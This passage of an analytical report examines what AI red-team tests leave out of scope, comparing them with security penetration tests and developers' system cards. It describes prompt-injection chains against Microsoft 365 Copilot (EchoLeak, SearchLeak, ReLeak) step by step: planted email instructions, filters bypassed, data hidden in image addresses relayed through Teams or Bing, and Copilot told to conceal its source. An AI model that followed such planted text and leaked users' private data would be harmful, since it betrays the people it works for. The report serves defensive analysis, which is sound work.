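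If CISA had stopped there, the water utility would have received an excellent report and deserved it for its speed. Instead, the testers continued as though an intruder had already got in, an approach known as "assumed breach". They took full control of the utility's main network and reached its cloud systems, as they had at the other organisation.

Both organisations had a weakness that good monitoring of individual computers did not fix. Software often has its own accounts for logging in to other software. Neither organisation had policies restricting when and how these accounts could connect to its cloud systems, and some applications had more permissions than they needed. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) adds that CISA's red team has never seen an organisation use such policies.

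Because CISA assumed a breach and let its own team skip getting past the utility's staff, the test cannot establish that a real attacker would have done so. It does show that the utility was relying heavily on those staff to catch every intruder early. The organisation needs to know both, and a single verdict of "passed" or "failed" would hide one.

### A certificate and a supplier's login

A certified system can also be less isolated in practice than its certification suggests. In 2013, attackers stole credit card details and other data belonging to 41 million customers of the American retailer Target. They first got into its network through a subcontractor for refrigeration, heating and air conditioning, according to GAO. Target had not connected its payment system directly to the internet, but the payment system reportedly shared a network with a system unrelated to payments, and the attackers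 reached it that way.

Gregg Steinhafel, Target's chief executive at the time, said afterwards that the company had been certified under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, about two months before the theft. The standard applies to systems that handle card data and to others connected to them. A company can reduce the number of systems that need assessment by separating its payment systems from the rest of its network. The assessment then depends on that separation, and at Target the attackers crossed from the rest of the network into the payment systems.

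The Target theft is limited evidence about scoping. Target has not published the assessors' full report, so outsiders cannot trace the theft to a documented exclusion, and the network may have changed after the assessors left. The theft does show that a certified company can be vulnerable through a supplier whose work is unrelated to card payments.

### European tests that begin with a bank's work

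European financial regulators have tried to prevent such gaps by starting with the work a bank does. The weapons tests started with a system and then excluded the parts that testers could not touch. Under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, a bank first identifies the work that must not be interrupted, such as making payments, and then traces the people, processes and technology that work depends on. Specialists study who might want to attack the bank and how, and the red team bases its attacks on their findings.

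Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by authorities to run this kind of exercise, a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. Each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions, on the live systems that support them. The firm proposes the scope, but its authority has to approve it, so a manager can't remove an awkward system just to lower the price, as a client of an ordinary testing firm can.

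DORA also requires a firm to identify the outside technology services that support its critical functions. If the test includes a supplier, the firm must arrange for the supplier to take part, but the firm remains responsible for the test. If a test attack on a large supplier could disrupt its other customers, several financial firms can agree to a joint test, for which the supplier hires the testers. The firm still needs permission, but it has to address this before the attack begins.

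A more detailed EU regulation from 2025 requires the active attack to last at least 12 weeks. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the attack, so the defenders have to respond as they would to a real intrusion. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review what happened together.

These rules address several of GAO's complaints, especially those about time and simulated connections, but they still leave choices. Testing "several" critical functions may leave some out, and a firm can replace much of its software in three years. Live testing can also cause disruption, and the firm has to manage that risk without making the attack unrealistic.

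Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the approach works, because DORA does not require anyone to publish the findings. The firm gives its authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs, and the authority confirms that the test met the requirements. Keeping the findings private protects banks with unrepaired flaws, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how much more these tests find than narrower ones.

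### Which lessons apply to AI

The lesson about connected systems applies to AI red teaming almost unchanged, because an intruder who reaches the email assistant's server can copy the mail on it without prompting the model.

Assumed breach also has a close equivalent in AI red teaming. Testers could start with a model that already obeys an attacker's instructions, then check whether the rest of the email assistant stops it from sending out confidential files. This would be useful even if the model had resisted every attack they tried, since a later attacker might find a better one. As with the water utility, the test would measure the strength of the remaining defences, not the chance of an attacker getting past the first.

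The European method would also bring some models into scope without a special rule for AI. If a bank relied on a language model to decide which payments to block, the model would support a critical function, so the bank would have to identify it. The approved test might still focus on something else.

Other parts of the security record are harder to apply to AI red teaming. CISA's team could tell whether it controlled a server, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot's medical advice is harmful, and the same prompt may produce a bad answer only once in fifty attempts. Repairs are also harder to confirm. A tester can check that a company has changed a default password, but a model that now refuses one harmful request may still answer a reworded version.

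All these tests also involved an intruder. A security team could follow every rule in DORA and never look for the harm an AI system can do without an attacker.

The numbers from these penetration tests do not carry over to AI, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of AI flaws lies outside the usual scopes. GAO deliberately chose the nine programmes for its interviews and warns that they do not represent every weapon. The organisation in CISA's 2024 account had asked for its test.

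Even experienced security testers are still working out how to examine AI. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E held three working groups on methods and tools for assessing AI systems and took part in an event that pitted offensive AI tools against defensive ones. It also reported that military cyber testers need more expertise in machine learning and cloud systems.

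## How much of an AI system do published red-team exercises test?

GAO's auditors had read the test reports, so they could list the parts of a weapon that testers had not examined. Outsiders have no comparable access to AI red teaming as a whole and must rely on research papers, a few companies' accounts of their own testing, and the documents that developers publish when they release a model. Most of this material covers the model rather than the rest of the system, partly because of what testers do and partly because of who publishes and why.

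### Ninety-nine AI papers and sixty-nine security papers

The most direct measurement comes from Sinha and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense. They compared which stages of an exercise were covered in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security. All 99 AI papers reported exploiting an AI component, but none reported a pre-engagement stage, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. The security papers covered the stages of an exercise better, but none reported exploiting an AI component.

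A security team testing the email assistant would first agree with the company on what it may attack, then scan for the machines and programs it can reach, work out which have weaknesses, and use one to get in. It might never send the assistant an email with hidden instructions. An AI team using the methods in the 99 papers would send that email, or paste its text into the model, but might never learn that the server storing the mail runs an old program with a well-known flaw.

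The missing pre-engagement stage matters most for scoping because that is when the parties agree on the scope. If a paper describes an attack but not this agreement, readers cannot tell whether the team excluded the servers, forgot them, or never had access to them. The paper therefore has no record of exclusions to check after a later failure.

The counts come from an earlier SEI technical report, *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (2025), which Anusha Sinha wrote with six colleagues. It is a systematic review, meaning that the researchers searched the literature by set rules and recorded the same information about each paper, in this case which stages of a red-team exercise it mentioned. Sinha and colleagues reuse the results in their later paper without restating the rules for choosing the 99 and the 69. Those rules could greatly affect the result. A search for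 "jailbreak" would find many papers about prompts, while a search for "machine learning security" might find more about stolen models and corrupted training data.

Adversa AI, a security vendor, gives more detail about the review in its summary, *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming* (2025). It reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct attacks through prompts, about 5 percent examined the databases from which a model retrieves information, and none examined the infrastructure on which a model runs. Only eight papers reported responsibly disclosing a flaw to the affected developer. These figures fit the SEI chart, but they call for some caution because the summary also puts jailbreaking at 85 percent of current AI red teaming, without explaining why this differs from the 94 percent of papers that dealt only with prompt attacks.

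### What a count of papers leaves out

Part of the contrast probably comes from the kinds of work that people publish. A university researcher can download a model, try a new way of writing jailbreaks and publish the success rate. The researcher has no client to agree a scope with and little reason to attack their own computer. Such a paper can be good research, and it is misleading only if someone takes it as a sample of how companies test their products.

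The zero on the security side has a similar weakness, because a team testing a network that contains no AI has no AI component to exploit. To find out whether security testers neglect AI, a reviewer would need to count only exercises whose targets included AI.

Private work is a bigger gap, because companies have good reasons to keep their test reports secret and may be least willing to release the most thorough ones. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* gives prices from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the "full stack". Suppliers evidently offer tests that go well beyond the model, but the price list does not show how many clients buy the expensive version.

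Studies of people at work could fill some of this gap. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming in organisations that develop generative AI, also criticises existing research on red-teaming methods for focusing mainly on the models. It notes that researchers have not fully examined how red teamers, outside experts, automated tools and users work together in a workplace. That collaboration is how a finding about a model would reach the engineer who looks after the server.

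The 99 papers are thus good evidence about the published literature but weak evidence about industry. They still matter to practice because companies learn methods from published research and adopt its tools. Sinha and colleagues describe the open-source tools for AI red teaming as mostly research code that focuses on the model and leaves out much of the software around it in a finished product.

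### Older complaints about narrow tests

Researchers had complained about vague and narrow tests before anyone published these counts. When politicians and companies were presenting red teaming as a main safeguard for AI, Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent exercises in industry and the research literature to find out what they covered, how teams organised them and how the results were judged. They concluded that red teaming was a useful broad label for many ways of reducing harm, but that treating it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", measures that look protective but do little to protect anyone. They offered a bank of questions for teams to answer to make future exercises more precise.

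The survey describes the field in early 2024, before the current generation of agents, and acknowledges that companies may have been doing effective work in private. It is now useful mainly as a record of how early the problem was visible.

Majumdar and colleagues argued in 2025 that red teaming began as a way of questioning a plan before anyone committed to it, and that AI developers have reduced it to a search for flaws in a model that already exists. They proposed supplementing this "micro-level" testing of the model with "macro-level" red teaming of the whole system, in seven stages from the first idea for a product to its retirement. At the first stage, a team might ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, it would ask how somebody could corrupt or intercept data passing between components, and whether the people meant to supervise the system could really do so.

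For the email assistant, this could mean asking whether it needs permission to send mail before anyone spends a week trying to trick it into sending some. Removing the permission would take less work than defending it, but a team that is given two weeks to attack a finished product is unlikely to get the chance to suggest removing it.

The proposal also has a drawback. If red teaming includes examining the business case, the data, the law and the system's eventual shutdown, almost every exercise will look too narrow, and "the red team didn't cover it" will no longer be a useful criticism. Majumdar and colleagues support their description of current practice with earlier literature and examples, but do not measure how common narrow tests are. A reader could accept their diagnosis and still prefer to have managers decide whether to build a product and the red team only attack what they build.

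These publications also share authors and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if separate groups had each counted a separate set of exercises. Anusha Sinha and Michael Feffer worked on the 2024 survey, the technical report that counted the papers, and the position paper that reused the counts. Majumdar and colleagues cite the 2024 survey.

### An old flaw in a video program

The best published counterexample comes from Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products, including both bare models and finished applications. One lesson is that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. Another is that testers do not need advanced mathematics to break an AI system, because simpler attacks often work.

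In one case, an application used generative AI to process videos. Ordinary software had to open and convert each uploaded video before the AI could process it. For this, the application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for handling audio and video. That version allowed server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider gets a server to send requests on the outsider's behalf.

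The attack exploits trust inside a company's network. A firewall might block a stranger who tries to contact an internal database directly, but allow a request from the company's own video server. An attacker can use a video file to trigger such a request because some formats are playlists that list the addresses from which a program should fetch each piece of the video. If the attacker lists an internal address and the program does not block it, the server will try to fetch whatever is there.

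The testers studied the services that the application used, prepared a malicious file and submitted it as a user would, then checked the replies for information about internal resources. An attacker could have used the same route to reach systems closed to the public and gain greater privileges. Microsoft's engineers updated FFmpeg to remove the known flaw. They also moved it into an isolated environment without network access, which limited what an attacker could do with any later flaw.

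A tester who only sent prompts to the model would have had almost no chance of finding this flaw, because the dangerous step happened before the model received anything, in a program that does not read prompts. The server would have fetched the attacker's address even if the model had refused every harmful request. Even a tester who tried harmful images or speech would have missed the flaw if the video played normally, because the attack lay in the file's structure rather than in what a viewer could see or hear.

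An ordinary security test could well have caught the outdated FFmpeg component, since checking for such components is routine. In a company that divides security and AI testing between two teams, both could have left FFmpeg unchecked, but Microsoft had one team that did both kinds of testing.

Microsoft's testers found the flaw themselves, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report that anybody else had used it, so the case is not an example of an exclusion that let an attacker in. It also cannot show how often such flaws occur, because Bullwinkel and colleagues chose a handful of cases to illustrate their lessons and did not publish a scope statement for each operation. Some of the 80 operations may have been as narrow as the tests in the academic papers. Microsoft's team was also examining its own company's products, so it had far less trouble than most testers getting permission to attack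 the software around the model.

### A drone that leaves its post

SEI researchers have since tried an exercise that starts from the whole system. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a war game in which a swarm of drones guards a military base. One person supervises the swarm with the help of an AI agent, and a computer-vision model scans for intruders. The defending team knew the system's design, but the attacking team had to infer the functions it would need, such as following a route, avoiding obstacles and reporting what it detects.

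Both teams used versions of STPA-Sec, a method that starts with the losses a system must prevent, such as an intruder entering the base. A team works backwards from a loss to the actions that could cause it, such as a drone failing to raise an alert, and then looks for attacks that would bring about those actions. The AI model is one of several possible targets.

The attackers proposed 21 attacks. The researchers judged 20 of them relevant to the defenders' design, and the defenders had failed to anticipate 11. Ten would have succeeded at least in part. In one successful attack, intruders created ambiguous signals at a distance to draw a drone off its planned route, since the drones automatically investigated such signals. The intruders could then approach unseen even if the vision model made no mistakes. Other proposals included draining a drone's battery and flooding the human supervisor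 with alerts.

A team with access only to the vision model could have tried another of the 21 attacks, in which intruders wear printed patterns to stop the model from recognising them. The researchers could not determine from the war game whether the patterns would work, and concluded that a practical test was needed. Walsh and colleagues thus found a broad range of weaknesses but did not prove most of them on real drones, whereas a narrow test of the patterns could have given a firm answer about one. The exercise also had only one scenario and one pair of teams, so the proportion of attacks that succeeded means little outside it.

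### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested in September 2026

Developers' own reports are more current than the research papers. A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared within two days of each other. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is for vetted customers who need help with sensitive work in fields such as biology.

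| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Hard conversations based on real use, without system-level safeguards; tests for users under 18 with their protections on | Standard tests on Mythos; further tests on the claude.ai website with the product's safety instructions |
| Jailbreaks | Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers against the model, without production safeguards | Internal and external attacks on the safeguards against cyber misuse |
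| Prompt injection | Automated attacks, including instructions hidden in outside content; external tests with the firm Gray Swan | External red teaming; separate tests of coding, computer use and web browsing |
| Tools and actions | Conversations in which the model could act through connected plug-ins | Malicious requests to agents that write code or operate a computer |
| Limits that the developer states | Jailbreak results cover one layer of protection; scores on hard cases do not show how often failures happen in normal use | A test of influence campaigns used simulated people, and Anthropic calls the result inconclusive |

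Both companies tested more than a model's answers to typed questions. They also tested agents with tools and attacks through outside content, which involve parts of layers 2 and 3 of the email assistant, so the pattern in the 99 papers does not fit these cards well. Some of the tests are closer to benchmarks than to red teaming, a distinction that Bullwinkel and colleagues also draw. A fixed set of prompts measures resistance to known attacks. OpenAI's adaptive attackers, which change their approach in response to the model's answers, come closer to imitating a determined person.

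OpenAI had a sound reason to turn off its production safeguards for the jailbreak tests. If a filter blocked every harmful answer, engineers would not notice that the model behind it had become easier to fool. OpenAI states that the results measure only one layer of protection and that its products have others, such as classifiers (programs that detect harmful content). Documenting this exclusion is useful because readers then know that the tests did not measure how well the full product resists jailbreaks.

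Results from separate tests of a model and its filter cannot be combined to show how many attacks would get past both. Suppose the model resists 99 percent of attacks and the filter stops 90 percent of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, one attack in a thousand succeeds. If the attacks that get past the model also tend to produce answers the filter misses, the rate could be as high as one in a hundred. Measuring the actual rate requires testing the model and filter together.

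Anthropic chose a configuration to suit the purpose of each test and promises to state which one it used. It treats the Mythos it tested as having no safeguards, to show what the model can do by itself, and uses Fable to represent what ordinary users experience. This is helpful, but vetted customers fall between the two because they receive a Mythos with some safeguards relaxed. A hospital laboratory with that access would have to ask how far either set of results applies to it.

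Anthropic's tests on claude.ai show how much configuration can matter. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In those tests, the website's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. A company that builds its own email assistant on the same model would write its own instructions and could not assume the same improvement.

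In OpenAI's automated prompt-injection tests, which hide instructions in outside content, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 percent of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79 percent. The failure rate fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. An assistant that read a thousand hostile emails similar to the test attacks might still follow the instructions in about two of them.

Published coverage can also shrink when models score well. OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models score so highly that the tests no longer distinguish between them. A customer who relies on connectors may still want to see that the newest model passes the Connectors test, but will now have to look to the broader automated tests.

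The system being tested can also change. On September 22, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark because its earlier tests had been set up wrongly. A week later, almost four weeks after first publishing the model's card, it added an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Anthropic has since released a newer version of its model, Fable 5.2. The ability scores on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, come from tests with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. A buyer who sets those scores beside the 5.1 safety results could be comparing different versions of the model with different protections.

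Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's tests of "cyber" risk show whether the company's own servers are secure. Anthropic's cyber chapter covers how well the model can find and exploit flaws in other people's software, including the Firefox browser, and how well safeguards prevent misuse of that skill. The security of the machines that run Claude is not among the seven areas Anthropic lists for its evaluations. OpenAI does describe some protections for its own systems, such as encrypting saved copies of the model and restricting access to them, but describing protections is different from reporting the results of an attempt to get past them.

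Anthropic's 200-page system card has no chapter on the servers, but this is weak evidence that nobody tested them. Anthropic pays outsiders to find flaws in its infrastructure under a separate programme, and a company could reasonably keep the results out of a document about a model. Still, the document is called a system card, and readers have to notice the omission for themselves.

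## What goes wrong where the model meets the software around it?

Suppose the company with the email assistant pays for two good tests. A model team attacks the language model and its filters, while a security team attacks the application, the mailboxes and the servers. Both teams do everything their contracts require. An outsider might still steal the company's mail by getting the model to write something that looks harmless but that the application handles in a harmful way. Sinha and colleagues point out that individually secure components can be vulnerable together because of how they interact. They expect flaws in complex AI systems to come more often from the way the model and its software depend on each other than from the model alone.

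### A link that each team leaves to the other

A hostile email could get the model to write a link whose web address contains a sentence from a confidential message. Anyone who clicked the link in the model's answer would send that sentence to the website's owner. The model team might see the link but expect the finished application to remove links to unknown sites. The security team might see that the application displays every link the model writes, but expect the model's developer to have trained it not to write harmful ones. Either team could settle this by asking the other, but neither contract requires it, and the two teams may never meet.

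The manager who receives both reports may not notice the problem either, because testers write down what they found and may not think to include what they assumed about somebody else's work.

Differences in training make such mistakes more likely. According to Sinha and colleagues, AI red teams and security red teams work mostly independently, with their own researchers, conferences and resources. A tester who has spent years on web applications may not expect a model to refuse an instruction nine times and follow it the tenth, while an AI specialist may not know how many requests a browser sends without the user clicking anything. Both teams can also overlook software that prepares material for a model, such as the outdated video program that Microsoft's testers found.

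An expectation can also be correct at first and become wrong later. Perhaps the application did remove links when the model team wrote its report, but a programmer then switched the filter off because employees complained about missing links. The model team's conclusion would no longer hold, and nobody would have told the programmer that it depended on the filter.

### Five layers out of six, four pairs out of fifteen

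The two tests look thorough if the manager counts layers, because together they cover five of the six. The model team tests the email assistant's model and safeguards (layers 1 and 2), and the security team tests its application code, data and servers (layers 3 to 5). Neither team tests the firmware and hardware (layer 6).

Six layers form 15 pairwise connections (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and only four of them lie inside one team's scope.

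| Pairs of layers | Number | Who has both layers in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| The model with its safeguards (1–2) | 1 | The model team |
| Application code, data and servers with each other (3–4, 3–5, 4–5) | 3 | The security team |
| Layer 1 or 2 with layer 3, 4 or 5 | 6 | Nobody, because these pairs cross the two scopes |
| Firmware and hardware with each of the other layers | 5 | Nobody, because neither team tests layer 6 |

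Only four of the 15 possible pairs of layers fall within a single scope, so at most 27 percent of the interactions between two layers get tested. The actual share may be lower, because a team can test two layers without testing how they affect each other. Some failures need three layers at once, and of the 20 possible groups of three, only application code, data and servers fall within a single scope.

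Hiring a third team to test only the firmware would cover all six layers but leave the number of pairs in scope at four. If the model team instead tested the application code as well, the number of layers covered would stay at five, but the number of pairs would rise to six. One team responsible for the first five layers would have ten pairs in scope, but less time for each.

These counts do not measure risk, because some pairs matter much more than others, and the parts of some pairs barely interact. The model and the application code exchange text every time an employee uses the assistant, and anyone who can send the employee an email can try to influence that exchange. The standing instructions and the servers have much less to do with each other, except that the instructions are stored on a server. Firmware faults can undermine everything above them, but a stranger with only an email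 account has no obvious way to reach the firmware through the model. A client who could afford to test one more pair would probably do best to choose the model and the application code.

### Two findings that look minor

Even when both teams notice something wrong, each may give its finding a low rating. The model team might report that the model occasionally follows instructions planted in an email, but rate this as low because the worst result in its tests was a strange sentence in a summary. The security team might report that the assistant's page loads pictures from any website, but rate this as low because only the model writes the page's contents and the team sees no way for an outsider to add a picture.

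Together, the two findings describe a way to steal mail. The address of a picture on a web page can carry text, just as a link can. If planted instructions make the model add a picture whose address contains a confidential sentence, the employee's browser will request the picture automatically, without a click, and send the sentence to whoever runs the website at that address.

Each team honestly rated the harm it could demonstrate, but a manager with a long list of repairs will start with the serious ones and may not get to either of these. The leaders of the organisation that CISA tested in 2024 made a similar judgement about a single web server. Bounty rules such as Google's can have the same effect on outside researchers, who may have nothing to submit if they have found only the model's half of the problem.

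### Two percent of ten thousand emails

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the manager is missing. Suppose the model follows 2 percent of planted instructions, and the application lets the model's output send data to outside websites. Over a period, the assistant reads 10,000 hostile emails, each with instructions to leak something. The expected number of leaks is the number of hostile emails, times the share of instructions the model follows, times the share of the resulting attempts that the application lets through:

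10,000 × 0.02 × 1 = 200

If the application blocks the route completely, the last number and the answer both become zero, even though the model is just as easy to fool.

The model team's report gives the 2 percent figure but doesn't cover what happens to the model's answer afterwards. The security team's report shows that the route is open, but not how often the model would send anything along it. Neither report gives the number of hostile emails, which the company might estimate from its mail filter's records. Someone has to combine these three pieces of information, because a manager who has only the model team's report cannot tell whether to expect 200 leaks or none.

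An average failure rate of 2 percent can seem safer than it is, because an attacker may need only one success. If each email independently has a 2 percent chance of causing a leak, 35 emails give the attacker slightly better than even odds of at least one leak. An attacker who notices which wording worked and reuses it could do better. But the mail filter would block some hostile emails, and the assistant might never read others.

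Better models leak less often, but the route stays open. At the rate of about one in 480 that OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra, the same 10,000 emails would still produce about 21 leaks. Blocking the route in the application prevents all of them, provided the block covers every way out. This illustrates Sinha and colleagues' observation that a secure system can contain insecure components if it has the right controls. The model team's percentage can't be used to check whether the block is complete.

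### Software that trusts the model's answer

Applications commonly decide what to allow by checking who is asking. When an employee signs in to the email assistant, the application lets the assistant read that employee's mail. If an outsider's email has influenced the model, the model still works with the employee's permissions and the application treats its answer like any other, so the outsider can get what they want even when every check on the employee's identity succeeds.

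*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) compares this to an older computer security problem, in which a program with few rights uses one with more rights to reach protected files. Ravia calls the AI version an "LLM scope violation", where "scope" means the information an email should be able to affect, not the scope of a test.

According to Willison (2025), data theft becomes possible whenever a system has what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and some way to send data out. He had already seen such attacks in a dozen products. None of the three conditions is a fault by itself. Employees want an AI assistant to read their private mail, much of that mail comes from outsiders, and web pages normally load pictures, which can send data out. A tester who checked the assistant's permissions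 would correctly find that it could read only what the employee could read.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend treating the model's output as untrusted until other software has checked it. They also recommend that the assistant answer from internal material by default and use outsiders' emails only when the employee asks for them. This would make data theft harder but the product less useful. An employee who asked for everything about a contract would get the company's own notes and might miss the client's objections.

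### EchoLeak, from an email to a picture

EchoLeak, the best-documented real case, combined all three ingredients. It was a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research group at the security company Aim Security, discovered it and told Microsoft in January 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

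Anyone outside the organisation could start the attack by emailing an employee. Microsoft had a filter to catch planted instructions before they reached the model, but the researchers wrote theirs as if they were meant for the human recipient, and the filter missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot searched the employee's material for relevant passages. The researchers had made the email touch on many workplace subjects, which increased the chance that a search would find it.

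Once the model received the email alongside confidential material, it followed the email's instructions. It picked out sensitive information and put it in a web address in its answer. Copilot had a second safeguard that removed links to outside websites, but it recognised only the usual link format. The researchers used a less common format that worked just as well.

At this point, the employee would still have had to click. The researchers removed that step by having the model add a picture, which the browser would try to load automatically. As a third safeguard, Microsoft had restricted the websites from which the page could load pictures. The researchers searched the permitted sites, most of them Microsoft's own, for one that would forward a request to another server. A SharePoint service would do this only if the employee had accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site, but a Microsoft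 Teams service required no invitation. The browser requested the picture through Teams, which forwarded the request to the attacker's server with the confidential text in the address. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect it.

Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack, although the employee still had to use Copilot in the ordinary way. Aim Labs described it as the first such attack on a major AI application. Willison saw it as an extended version of a familiar attack. That seems fair, since it was new mainly in needing no click and getting past several safeguards in a row.

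EchoLeak involved the first five layers described for the email assistant. The model followed an outsider's instructions, two filters failed, the page loaded a picture, Copilot had the employee's access to data, and another cloud service relayed the request. A model team could have found that the filter missed some planted instructions, and a security team could have found that Microsoft Teams would fetch an outside address on request. The security team's finding might have looked fairly harmless without a way to make Copilot put secrets into that address.

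Microsoft started repairs earlier and finished a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes images and the less common type of link from outsiders' material. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives Microsoft's official description as "AI command injection", which fits the start of the chain better than the end. Someone searching the catalogue for flaws in Teams might not think to look under that description.

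SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft announced the flaw on June 11 and said nobody had exploited it in the wild. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but considers it very likely that organisations using Copilot were at risk until the repair. The flaw's critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10, reported by TechRepublic, describes how much damage it could have done.

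EchoLeak does not prove that an earlier test had excluded the connection between Copilot's model and the software around it. Neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral describe what Microsoft's testers examined. Microsoft had foreseen the general danger, since it had built separate filters for planted instructions and outside links and had restricted where images could come from. Its red team also described a similar email attack in 2025. Testers may have tried the whole route and missed the unusual link format or the relay through Teams, or they may have tested each safeguard separately and found that it usually worked.

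It is also unclear which single defence would have helped most. Reddy and Gujral write that strictly separating outsiders' text from internal material could have blocked the attack, but in their chart of defences this does not stop the final leak, while tighter limits on where the page can send requests do. They worked from published material and ran no experiments, so the chart reflects their reasoning about what should work. If the chart is right, the model team would be testing the defence that makes the attack less likely to start, and the security team would be testing the one that prevents the leak.

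### SearchLeak, one year later

In June 2026, the data-security company Varonis disclosed another attack chain in the same product, which Microsoft had already fixed. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that needed one click on a link to Microsoft's own website. The link opened Copilot's search page with a search already filled in. Copilot treated the search text as instructions, so an attacker could use the link to make it search the victim's mail and put what it found in an image URL.

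Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in Copilot's answer into plain text, but only after the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers as it writes them, so the browser requested a picture specified in the code before the safeguard acted. The page also restricted where pictures could come from, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was on the permitted list, and its image search would fetch a picture from any address it received.

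| Layer | EchoLeak (2025) | SearchLeak (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Followed instructions in an outsider's email | Followed instructions in the link's search text |
| 2. Instructions and safeguards | One filter missed the planted instructions; another missed an unusual link format | The safeguard on the answer acted too late |
| 3. Application code and tools | The page loaded a picture automatically | The page loaded a picture while the answer was still arriving |
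| 4. Data stores and user permissions | Copilot could read what the employee could read | Copilot could search what the employee could read |
| 5. Servers and cloud | A Teams service passed the request on | Bing's image search passed the request on |
| 6. Firmware and hardware | No known role | No known role |

Varonis notes that each of the three weaknesses "might seem manageable" alone, and that the attack needed all three. If Copilot had not obeyed the search text, the attacker could not have put a picture in the answer. If the safeguard had acted sooner, the picture would have become harmless text. If Bing had not fetched outside addresses, the page's restrictions would have stopped the data from leaving. Security testers have known for years about web flaws like the relay and the timing problem, but the AI weakness gave an attacker a new way to use them.

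Even the complete chain was hard to rate. Microsoft called it critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). If experts disagree this much about a complete attack, a tester who has found only one part of it is unlikely to predict how serious the whole attack is.

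Varonis's published example stole the subject line of an email, which may contain a login code. Varonis says the same method could reach meeting details and company files, because Copilot could search them on the victim's behalf. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reported that there was no public evidence that criminals had used the attack when Varonis disclosed it.

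Varonis does not discuss the scope of Microsoft's earlier tests, so SearchLeak, like EchoLeak, cannot show that a test had excluded the connection. It does suggest that a company can be slow to apply lessons from one product to another. Varonis had already used the same kind of link against the personal version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt, and was surprised that it also worked on the business version. Sinha and colleagues describe a similar failure between companies. After OpenAI repaired a flaw that let outsiders extract a model's training data, Google released models with the same flaw.

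### More features, more ways out

On December 3, 2026, the team that had discovered EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as zero-click chains that use emails to steal data. All three start much as EchoLeak did, with instructions planted in an email that Copilot later reads while answering an ordinary question, but they differ in how the data gets out.

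One method again used a picture that Bing fetched, according to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. In another, Copilot created a document with confidential text in a link, and Microsoft's own background software sent the text out when it processed the file. The third used Copilot's ability to run small programs, which were supposed to have no network access, but the researchers got around the restriction and sent data directly to an outside server.

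Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft closed the route through Copilot's programs on September 17 and the other two in November. Cato knows of no affected customers. Cato and Varonis both sell protection for AI systems, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft's repairs confirm that the flaws were real.

Bing's reappearance in a later attack shows a risk in how companies repair attack chains. Breaking any one link would have stopped SearchLeak, so Microsoft may have blocked that attack while leaving Bing usable in another. Or Microsoft may have closed one route through Bing and the researchers found a second. In either case, rerunning SearchLeak would have shown that the repair worked, but not whether attackers could combine the remaining weaknesses with something new.

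The other two chains depended on features that do more than display an answer. Each new feature can interact with everything already in the product, so the number of connections grows faster than the number of parts. If the company let the email assistant run programs and counted this as a seventh layer, the new layer would pair with each of the existing six. The total would rise from 15 pairs to 21, and the two teams' old reports would cover none of the six new pairs.

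## What can go wrong in hardware, firmware and cloud isolation?

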